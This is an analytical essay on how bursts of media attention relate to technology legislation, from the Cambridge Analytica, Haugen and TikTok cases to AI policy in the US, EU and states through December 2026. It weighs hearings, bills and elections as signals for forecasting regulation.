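On March 17, 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook had let the quiz's developer collect data on their friends too. Facebook later said up to 87 million people might have been affected.

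Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified in the Senate on April 10 and in the House on April 11, less than four weeks after the story broke. Many members told him they wanted a federal privacy law, but Congress has never passed a general one. The closest attempt cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022 but never reached the floor. In November 2026, *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick) still urged Congress to pass comprehensive privacy legislation.

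A vague forecast of regulation could still have looked correct, because Trump signed a law on internet liability the day Zuckerberg testified in the House. The law made websites easier to sue or prosecute for knowingly helping sex traffickers. It narrowed Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. But the House had passed the bill in February, before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Axios' *What the Big Tech hearings really accomplished* (2021) described this "small Section 230 carveout" as the only real action Congress had taken.

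California acted much faster on privacy. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had started working on a privacy ballot measure before the scandal, and his campaign collected more than 600,000 signatures. He offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a privacy law by June 28, 2018, the last day he could withdraw it. Technology companies disliked the bill but disliked the measure more, because legislators would have found it very hard to amend after voters approved it. Both chambers passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously on June 28, and the governor signed it that day. It gave Californians the right to see and delete the data companies held on them and to stop companies from selling it.

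California's privacy law passed 103 days after the Cambridge Analytica story. The scandal probably helped, since it made the ballot measure more likely to win and led Facebook to stop funding the campaign against it. But the law passed when it did because of the deadline for withdrawing the measure, which a forecaster could have looked up. The law later became an obstacle in Congress. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, objected to the 2022 federal privacy bill because it would have overridden many of California's protections.

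The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took longer. It confirmed in March 2018 that it was investigating Facebook. On July 24, 2019, it announced a settlement, approved by its commissioners 3–2, that included a $5 billion penalty and new restrictions on how the company handled data. The FTC could seek such a large penalty because it accused Facebook of breaking a privacy order the company had agreed to in 2012. As with FTX, the scandal led to a large enforcement case under powers the government already had. A forecast of a penalty within a year would have been a false alarm, because the case took sixteen months.

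### Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act

In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied the documents, testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5. Three weeks later, officials from Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube told senators that they would help Congress write new rules. According to Roll Call's *Under scrutiny, social media platforms make vague pledges to Congress* (2021), they mostly declined to endorse any particular bill.

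The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on February 16, 2022. It would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to children, such as eating disorders. Haugen's testimony very likely contributed to the bill, since both senators had questioned her four and a half months earlier. KOSA's introduction is a success for the view that bursts of media attention open policy windows, although the bill had not become law.

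The Senate took more than two years to vote on KOSA. Before the vote, the Judiciary Committee questioned the chief executives of Meta (Facebook's parent company), TikTok, Snap, X and Discord on January 31, 2024. Zuckerberg apologized to parents whose children had been harmed on social media. Fortune (2024) reported that Snap had endorsed KOSA that week and that X endorsed a different bill at the hearing, one on child sexual abuse material. *Congress' Blame Game Won't Keep Children Safe Online* (2024), from ITIF, a think tank often skeptical of technology regulation, criticized the senators for spending their time assigning blame instead of discussing solutions.

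One modest law, the REPORT Act, followed the hearing. President Biden signed it on May 7, 2024, and it requires online companies to report more kinds of child exploitation and keep the evidence for longer. The Senate had already passed the bill in December 2023, so the hearing may have helped it through the House but did not start it.

On July 30, 2024, the Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3, along with an update of the 1998 children's privacy law. Some House Republicans feared that officials would use the duty of care to censor speech, and House leaders never held a floor vote. The bill expired in January 2025, more than three years after Haugen testified. A forecast that it would become law, based on public anger and the Senate's support, would have been wrong.

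People who worked on these bills blamed the deadlock on lobbying and partisanship, but also on real disagreement about privacy and free speech, as Fung reports in *Congress hasn't been able to make social media safer. Here's why*. The law professor Mary Graw Leary puts more weight on lobbying. *From the Courtroom to Congress*, her 2026 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, cites a study that found eight large technology companies had spent $71 million on lobbying in a year. Meta had about one lobbyist for every six members of Congress. Lobbying probably matters a great deal when a bill's supporters disagree about its wording, because opponents need only keep the disagreement going. But it can't be the whole explanation, since TikTok also lobbied heavily and lost.

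### The children's bills of 2026

The latest burst of media attention began in court. In late March 2026, a jury in New Mexico found Meta liable for harm to children, and a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to one young user, according to Legis1 (2026). On the day of that verdict, Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Youth Safety Verdicts Drive Calls for Hill Action* (2026) reported that senior Republicans in both chambers thought the trials made legislation more urgent. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the verdicts on May 13, seven weeks later.

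The House already had a bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combined a dozen smaller bills and dated from March 3, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026). The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it that month on a party-line vote. According to The Washington Times (2026), the bill's version of KOSA was at least the third House Republican rewrite in two years. Each rewrite was meant to satisfy more Republicans and survive lawsuits, and House Democrats opposed them all.

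In June, the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a compromise that let states keep stricter laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House passed the bill on June 29 by 267 votes to 117. Guthrie had used a fast procedure that requires support from two thirds of those voting, so the bill had only 11 votes to spare. The bill requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and to offer parents more controls, but it doesn't impose a duty of care on them.

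This was the full House's first vote on any version of KOSA, about three months after the verdicts. The verdicts may have helped bring Guthrie and Pallone together, but the bill had been introduced before them, and the dispute over the duty of care began even earlier.

On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA, which includes the duty of care, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Shortly before the autumn recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, one of the three senators who had voted against it in 2024, objected. In October, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media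 ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that members of each chamber still described the duty of care as a red line. Both bills will expire unless the two chambers pass the same text before January 3, 2027.

The White House has complicated the bargaining. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating with Blackburn in June to support KOSA in return for overriding some state AI laws. Leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to put their own online safety measures into the annual defense bill. More attention had brought in more people with conditions, much as the view that publicity slows legislation predicts. The timing fits that view less well, because attention had been high for years and the House moved soon after attention rose again.

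States acted without waiting for Congress. On August 26, eight days into a trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, restrict teenagers' use at night, check users' ages and accept an independent auditor. Two weeks later, California's governor signed 13 child online safety bills. One bars platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay and personalized feeds, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

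In December 2021, two months after Haugen testified, Fortune (2021) published a prediction that Congress would keep using social media as a campaign issue while states wrote the rules and courts decided which ones stood. That prediction has been much more accurate than the senators' promises. California passed a law on the design of children's online services the following September, and a federal judge blocked it a year later.

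### Seven weeks for TikTok

Congress can move quickly. On March 5, 2024, Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance refused, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app. The House passed the bill on March 13 by 352 votes to 65, and Biden signed a revised version on April 24, 50 days after its introduction.

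TikTok had its biggest burst of media attention in Washington in March 2023, when its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, testified for about five hours. A Senate bill that would have let the government restrict foreign technology was also attracting attention, but it stalled after critics said it gave officials too much power. No TikTok law passed in the following twelve months, so a one-year forecast based on a simple count of news stories would have been wrong.

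During that year, a small group of House members worked quietly on a narrower bill with help from the Justice Department. By the time they introduced it, it had sponsors from both parties, and government lawyers thought they could defend it in court. This resembles Kingdon's account of specialists preparing a solution and Culpepper's quiet politics, although here the lack of publicity hurt the company.

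KOSA had also had a text since 2022, but no version that the leaders of both chambers would accept. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, backed the TikTok bill, and Biden had promised to sign it. Its supporters also argued that it would protect national security, because the Chinese government could use ByteDance to spy on Americans or influence what they watched. That argument appealed to Republicans who distrusted rules on speech, and the bill did not restrict American companies' products.

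Publicity did not stop the TikTok bill. On March 7, TikTok showed many users a message urging them to call their representatives, and the calls overwhelmed some congressional offices. The same tactic had helped defeat SOPA and PIPA, but the House committee voted 50–0 for the bill that afternoon. Some members thought the calls proved their point about the app's influence. Opponents of the piracy bills had found wavering members in both parties, whereas this committee had already made up its mind when TikTok's users called.

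Even so, the bill slowed in the Senate, where several members wanted more time. In April, House leaders gave ByteDance a longer deadline and attached the bill to a $95 billion package, mostly aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Senators who wanted the aid could not easily reject the TikTok provision, and the Senate passed the package 79–18. In December 2024, KOSA's supporters tried to attach their bill to year-end spending legislation, but they needed the support of House leaders, and Johnson would not agree.

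The law took much longer to enforce than to pass. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on January 17, 2025, and TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day as the deadline arrived. On January 20, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He delayed enforcement four more times, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was well under way. The sale closed on January 22, 2026, a year late. A group of investors that included Oracle took control of the American business, while ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, the most the law allows. The new company licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance, and critics doubt that this complies with the law's ban on cooperating over the algorithm.

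It would have been correct to forecast that Congress would pass a TikTok law by May 2024, but wrong to forecast that on March 1, 2025, TikTok would either have a new American owner or be offline in the United States. The law set a deadline, but the president chose when to enforce it.

### Australia's age limit

Australia responded to a similar worry with a national law within months. In May 2024, News Corp's Australian newspapers began a campaign to keep children under 16 off social media, and the premier of South Australia asked a former chief justice to draft a law. The opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised an age limit in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did the same in September. His government introduced its bill on November 21, the public had about one day to comment, and parliament passed the bill on November 29.

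Australia's law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. It took effect on December 10, 2025. By mid-January, platforms had shut or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the regulator.

This may be the best example here of a press campaign leading to a statute, although the newspapers were not neutral. Meta had announced in March 2024 that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news, so News Corp had a commercial dispute with the company it was asking the government to regulate.

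Australia's political system also made the law easier to pass. The prime minister's party controls the lower house and its members nearly always vote together, so no committee chair could hold up the bill. The government lacked a majority in the Senate, but the opposition had called for an age limit before the government did. Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment's broad protection of speech, which has shaped the American argument over the duty of care.

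Those advantages do not guarantee that an Australian technology bill will pass. On November 24, in the same two weeks, the government abandoned a bill on online misinformation because it could not find enough votes in the Senate. The same minister was responsible for that bill and the age limit. The main difference was that the opposition supported the age limit and opposed the misinformation bill. A forecaster could have learned this from public statements.

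### How many hearings for each law?

The American record looks like this if each burst gets twelve months to produce a federal statute on its main subject.

| Start of the burst | First hearing | Federal statute within a year | Examples of binding action elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | 24 days later | None | California's privacy act; FTC penalty |
| Haugen's documents, September 2021 | 17 days later | None | California's children's design law, later blocked |
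| Chief executives' hearing, January 2024 | Same day | REPORT Act, already through the Senate | New York's law on addictive feeds |
| Verdicts against Meta and YouTube, March 2026 | 7 weeks later | None so far | Meta's settlement; California's 13 bills |

The hearings came quickly, which fits the statistical link between media storms and hearings. The table's third column is far less encouraging for forecasting regulation, and the table covers only the famous bursts of media attention.

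A complete count of technology hearings would require a dataset like *Congressional Hearings* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025), which covers every hearing since 1946. The available counts are narrower. IAPP's *How US Congress is failing children by its legislative inaction* (2023) reported that the law professor Tim Wu had counted 39 hearings since 2017 on how social media affects children's mental health. Leary counted more than 40 on technology and child protection between 2019 and May 2026. These two counts are hard to reconcile, so Wu and Leary must have used different definitions. The San Juan Daily Star reported that Meta's executives alone had testified 33 times between 2017 and January 2024.

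By comparison, Congress has passed about four statutes since 2018 that put significant new duties on social media companies: the sex-trafficking law, the TikTok law, the REPORT Act, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images posted without consent. Only the last two both came after 2019 and deal substantially with protecting children, a ratio of at least 20 of Leary's hearings to each law. The list would be longer if it included laws on online marketplaces or government phones.

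Several hearings can contribute to the same law, so a ratio of 20 to 1 does not mean that each hearing has a 5 percent chance of leading to one. The frequency of hearings is a bigger problem for a forecaster. Leary's count works out to about one every ten weeks. At that rate, nearly any date falls within a few months of a hearing, whether or not a law passes then, so nearly every new law would come close to a hearing even if the two were unrelated. A hearing on children and social media is therefore very weak evidence about whether a law is near.

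Votes on a bill's text are more informative than hearings, but they also have limits. KOSA has won unanimous committee approval three times and 91 votes on the Senate floor without becoming law. It has never had a single text that the speaker, enough senators and the president would all accept, as the TikTok bill did. Forecasters can usually check public statements for that kind of agreement, which is a better guide than another hearing.

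Hearings will become an even weaker sign of coming legislation in 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and many of them have promised investigations. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, keep a running list of these, which covers AI companies, data centers and platforms. The new chairs can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, but Trump can veto their bills. They will also be short of staff to write those bills. Congressional committees have just over half the staff they had in the early 1990s, and Lenhart, in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (2026), blames this for investigations that amount to a letter, a press release and a hearing made for TikTok.

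For children's online safety, how House Democrats handle the duty of care is the better indicator. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who backed the KIDS Act, said he would have written the bill differently, "But we're not in the majority", according to his office's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. His party will hold the majority from January. If its leaders adopt the Senate's wording, the largest disagreement between the chambers will disappear, whether or not anyone holds another hearing.

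## Attention to AI and government action, 2022 to 2026

News coverage of AI has jumped many times since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments have also acted on AI many times, so a researcher can easily find a burst of coverage shortly before almost any rule. A fair test has to pick the bursts without looking at what governments did next.

### Choosing the bursts first

*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) shows one way to do this, although the study is not about AI. Its researchers counted monthly news articles on nine topics in Factiva, a news database, and also collected Google search data. They defined a peak as one or a few consecutive months well above the topic's long-term trend, and found 48 peaks in the news and 40 in searches. They then asked two AI chatbots to name a prominent event for each peak, and the chatbots agreed on all but three.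 This agreement confirms less than it seems to, because almost every month contains some prominent event and the chatbots probably learned from much of the same text.

Measuring bursts against the trend matters a great deal for AI because coverage has risen so steeply. An amount of coverage that would have been a burst in 2016 would have been very low for a week in 2025. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that articles containing both a term for AI and a term for risk grew from 0.31 percent of *Wall Street Journal* articles in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022.

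Shen also used software to sort the articles by type of risk and checked what the newspaper was reporting when each measure peaked. The peaks in the category labeled "misinformation" came mainly from government activity, such as progress on the European Union's AI Act, presidential orders and state laws, along with companies' voluntary safety commitments. This supports the view that news coverage follows government action. But the finding covers one category in a business newspaper, whose readers are unusually interested in regulation, and Shen aimed to explain stock returns rather than forecast laws.

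Shen's data end in 2025, so any list of bursts of media attention to AI through 2026 involves some judgment. The list should at least include famous bursts that led to no government action.

### ChatGPT, the open letters and Biden's order

On March 22, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. On May 16, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who suggested that a new agency should license powerful models. Two weeks later, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

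Congress passed no AI safety law in response, but President Biden signed an executive order on October 30, 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but it counts as a binding action because it also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. A forecast at ChatGPT's launch that the federal government would take binding action on AI within a year would have been correct, but a forecast that Congress would pass a statute would have been a false alarm.

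The burst probably affected what the order contained. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, so officials were already working on AI before ChatGPT. But the Blueprint was not binding and dealt mainly with harms like discrimination by automated systems. The order's reporting requirement for very large models was new. The order was also easy to undo. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

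In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) found that the British government also changed its approach to AI because it came to see the new models as a threat to humanity. The government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up an institute to test models, but neither step imposed a legal duty on any company.

### How the burst changed Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI systems according to their use, with strict requirements for software that screens job applicants, for example, and almost none for spam filters. This approach left a gap for chatbots, which people can use for nearly anything.

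EU member states agreed on their version of the AI Act on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. It included a short section on general-purpose AI, which they had begun discussing well before the release, but left the detailed requirements for later. In June 2023, the European Parliament added much fuller obligations for developers of the models behind chatbots. The final law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

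The EU would almost certainly have passed an AI law without ChatGPT, but it would probably have asked less of the companies that build general-purpose models. As with the EU's cryptocurrency law, a burst of attention affected the content of a rule that officials were already writing. The attention also brought in opponents. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted these companies to regulate themselves, and the negotiators had to compromise. The law entered into force in August 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release, and the requirements for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses.

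OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and took him back within days, and the story dominated technology news. European negotiators reached their final deal three weeks after the dismissal, but they had scheduled the session before it, so this burst of coverage does not explain the timing. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Microsoft and several other companies to hand over information about their partnerships. No new rule on how AI companies govern themselves followed, so a forecast of one would have been a false alarm.

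### Two kinds of deepfake in January 2024

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice told them not to vote. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, which made most automated calls that use them illegal without the recipient's consent. The lead time was 18 days. The commission already had the legal power to make this ruling and had opened an inquiry into AI and phone calls the previous November.

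Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X in the same week as the event that likely triggered the ruling. One post was viewed tens of millions of times. Within days, senators introduced a bill to let victims of such images sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the House never voted on it.

A different bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2024. Cruz often cited the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude images of her before the Swift images appeared. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the House did not act in time, so both chambers had to start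 again in 2025. By then Melania Trump supported it. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, almost sixteen months after the Swift images spread.

The images probably helped the law by introducing many people to the problem. Even so, a forecast that the law would follow within a year would have been wrong. The law also had unusual advantages, because hardly anybody defends such images and its sponsors did not have to decide how to regulate AI in general.

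### California, New York and the fight over state laws

California's legislature passed a much more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 and asked a group of experts for advice.

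Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 became law with less publicity than the failed bill had received, which fits the view that attention can block rules. But it also demanded much less of companies, so the difference in publicity may have had little to do with the outcome.

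New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, the act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes.

Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. The ban got so little attention at first that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about it. As coverage increased, governors, state attorneys general and children's groups campaigned against the ban. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. This is good evidence that attention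 can lead Congress to drop a provision, although this provision would have reduced regulation.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. The order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

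### Who leads whom in AI policy

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, studied where the US government's attention to AI comes from by analyzing 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020 (*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff, 2023). The events and statistics that the documents cited as reasons to act were overwhelmingly about economic benefits or competition with other countries. The documents rarely cited events that showed social or ethical harm. Many mentioned ethics in general terms, but these statements often did not lead to specific proposals.

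If that pattern has lasted, a burst of coverage about China's progress in AI should be more likely to influence federal policy than one about a biased algorithm. But strategy documents are an imperfect guide to what influences officials, who may leave out an embarrassing scandal.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared the timing of attention to AI in about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Its first model measured whether the groups' attention rose in the same week. The table shows the changes that accompanied a fairly large rise (one standard deviation) in each group's attention.

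| Group whose attention rose | Associated change in the other group |
|---|---|
| Public | 22 percent more tweets from Congress |
| *New York Times* | 13 percent more tweets from Congress |
| Congress | 8.5 percent more *New York Times* articles |
| Congress | 2.4 percent more public tweets |

The 13 percent comes to less than one extra tweet a week from all of Congress. A second model included all three groups together and used the previous two weeks to predict the next one. The public still seemed to lead Congress, but the newspaper's influence was no longer clear. In both models, Congress responded to public tweets about AI in general and about its economic uses. Congress showed no clear response to tweets about ethics or geopolitical competition.

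These results seem to contradict Barberá and colleagues, who found little sign that Congress followed the general public. But people who use the hashtag #AI are more like enthusiasts than a cross-section of the public. Schiff also warns that outside events could have affected everyone at once. The link with news coverage was small, even for something as easy as tweeting. The study ends three years before ChatGPT, so the link may be stronger now.

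State legislators were more open to ethical arguments. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) sent some legislators expert information about AI policy and others a story about it. Compared with a control group, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. Messages about ethics worked as well as messages about the economy. However, engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which takes much less commitment than voting for a bill.

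Many early state laws on AI also passed without much conflict between the parties. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four legislative debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that supporters could often avoid a partisan fight by attaching an AI bill to a less divisive subject, like insurance. This became harder as lobbying grew more organized and legislators moved on to stricter rules. The parties may therefore have agreed more easily before ChatGPT, even though far fewer people were paying attention to AI. The evidence is limited, because only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted answered the survey and all four debates ended in a law.

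Bruinsma and colleagues also judged whether the main argument in each of their 74 Swedish opinion pieces concerned a risk. Articles became much more frequent from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, especially those about near-term risks such as biased policing software. Eleven articles made an argument about long-term or existential risk, and politicians wrote none of them. Nine of the politicians' 14 articles made no argument about risk.

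The researchers divided the articles among three readers and had each article read only once, so there is no check on how consistently the readers judged them. The sample is also small. Still, a forecaster who expected Swedish politicians to take up the academics' warnings would have been wrong, at least until October 2023, when the data end.

### New models and campaign money in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave access only to selected organizations. The release of Claude Fable 5 caused another burst of media attention, which campaigners for AI safety rules treated as a chance to press for legislation.

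Michigan Public reported in late June that federal AI bills had stalled in Congress despite bipartisan support for action. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said lawmakers were putting little energy into writing federal standards before the election.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a comprehensive proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Leaders of both parties greeted it and several other efforts "with a shrug", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, the problem and a possible solution were present, but the political conditions for passing it were not. The hardest question was still whether a federal law should override state laws. House Republican leaders wanted broad limits on the states, while many Democrats and some Republicans opposed such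 limits.

Both sides of that argument were also spending money on the election. By June 22, political groups focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, Michigan Public reported, citing the nonprofit OpenSecrets. Leading the Future, which wants national standards instead of separate state rules, had spent $23.5 million. Much of its money comes from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups affiliated with Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, had spent $16.6 million. Anthropic had announced a $20 million contribution to a related nonprofit.

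More than $15 million went into a Democratic primary in Manhattan whose candidates included Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act in the state assembly. The technology critic Molly White doubted that one new member of Congress would have much effect on AI law, but thought the groups spending the money wanted to send a message to other politicians. If so, the spending matters to a forecaster even when the candidate it supports loses, because members of Congress learn that voting either way on AI could draw heavy spending against them.

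This spending partly fits the view that attention makes quiet compromise harder. However, companies on both sides had been preparing for a fight over federal law for some time and would probably have spent heavily even without the spring and summer bursts of attention.

### The warnings of September 2026

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every field. The largest burst of attention that autumn came afterward, so it cannot explain why they wrote the bill, though earlier bursts might have contributed.

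The September burst followed a series of warnings from inside the AI industry. In *Fox News*, the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), which is critical of the network, described experts pleading for more regulation and a whistleblower who thought superintelligence could destroy humanity by the end of the decade. The warnings were the top story on the evening news on September 14. Bonilla (2026), writing from a conservative viewpoint in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, complained that the coverage was hysterical. In *Top News/Talk Media Stories This Past Week (September 14-18)*, the trade magazine TALKERS (2026) ranked "AI Danger Warnings" second among subjects on American talk radio, behind the midterm elections.

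This was clearly a burst, but a ranking cannot show whether it met the test for a media storm.

Politicians reacted within a day or two. NPR reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for "decisive congressional action immediately". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said AI companies could slow down voluntarily. He rejected a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its lead over China. Graham (2026), another conservative critic of the coverage, reported in *BROADCAST BIAS* that President Trump called the fears a "hoax". The parties were not completely united, since Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, joined Sanders in calling for restrictions on the technology.

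Most members were about to leave Washington until after the election, so it was a bad time to pass a new law. Democrats also had a reason to wait, since they expected to win at least one chamber and could hope to get a bill in January that was closer to what they wanted. This is another way attention can delay legislation. If a burst makes an issue more important to a party that expects to gain power soon, that party may become less willing to compromise now.

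The White House held an AI summit at the end of September. According to Houck's *We Are DOOMED* (2026), it ended without new regulations, which frustrated ABC and CBS. At about the same time, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

Despite the television coverage, no AI safety law passed before November. The congressional calendar and Johnson's statement were already enough to rule one out. Forecasting beyond November was harder because the election could change who controlled the calendar.

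### An election that was only partly about AI

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to the Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). If public concern about AI caused that result, the 2026 bursts of media attention could influence regulation through voters.

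People who follow technology policy disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victories. The Information, in *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, attributed them at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, went further, claiming that a majority of voters had taken a stand against the technology industry. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, did not think AI had decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, similarly noted that AI was rarely the main campaign issue.

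Hashim's view is more convincing, partly because he writes about AI policy and has good reason to find AI important. The election also took place during a war with Iran and widespread anger about prices. Most of the Democratic gains would probably have happened without the September warnings. If so, the chance of an AI law rose mainly because of a change in Kingdon's politics stream, and a count of AI stories would have been a poor way to forecast it.

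AI had a more direct effect on local policy. Hashim reports that voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. These votes could produce binding rules without action by Congress. But they address a different concern from the warnings about superintelligence, and most of the measures would have had to qualify for the ballot before September.

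The industry's money bought little protection. According to Hashim, Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive general-election race it had entered, while groups that support safety rules did well. He expects this to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry. That seems likely, though a wave this large would have defeated many candidates regardless of their funding.

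### Congress in December 2026

Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, including at least 56 Senate seats, but they will need up to four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can still veto any bill. To override him, Democrats would need as many as 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House.

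Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, founded by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would be the first congressional caucus for the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group of members that cannot subpoena anyone or send a bill to the floor, so it is a weaker sign of binding action than even a committee hearing. It could still matter if its members agree on the text of a bill.

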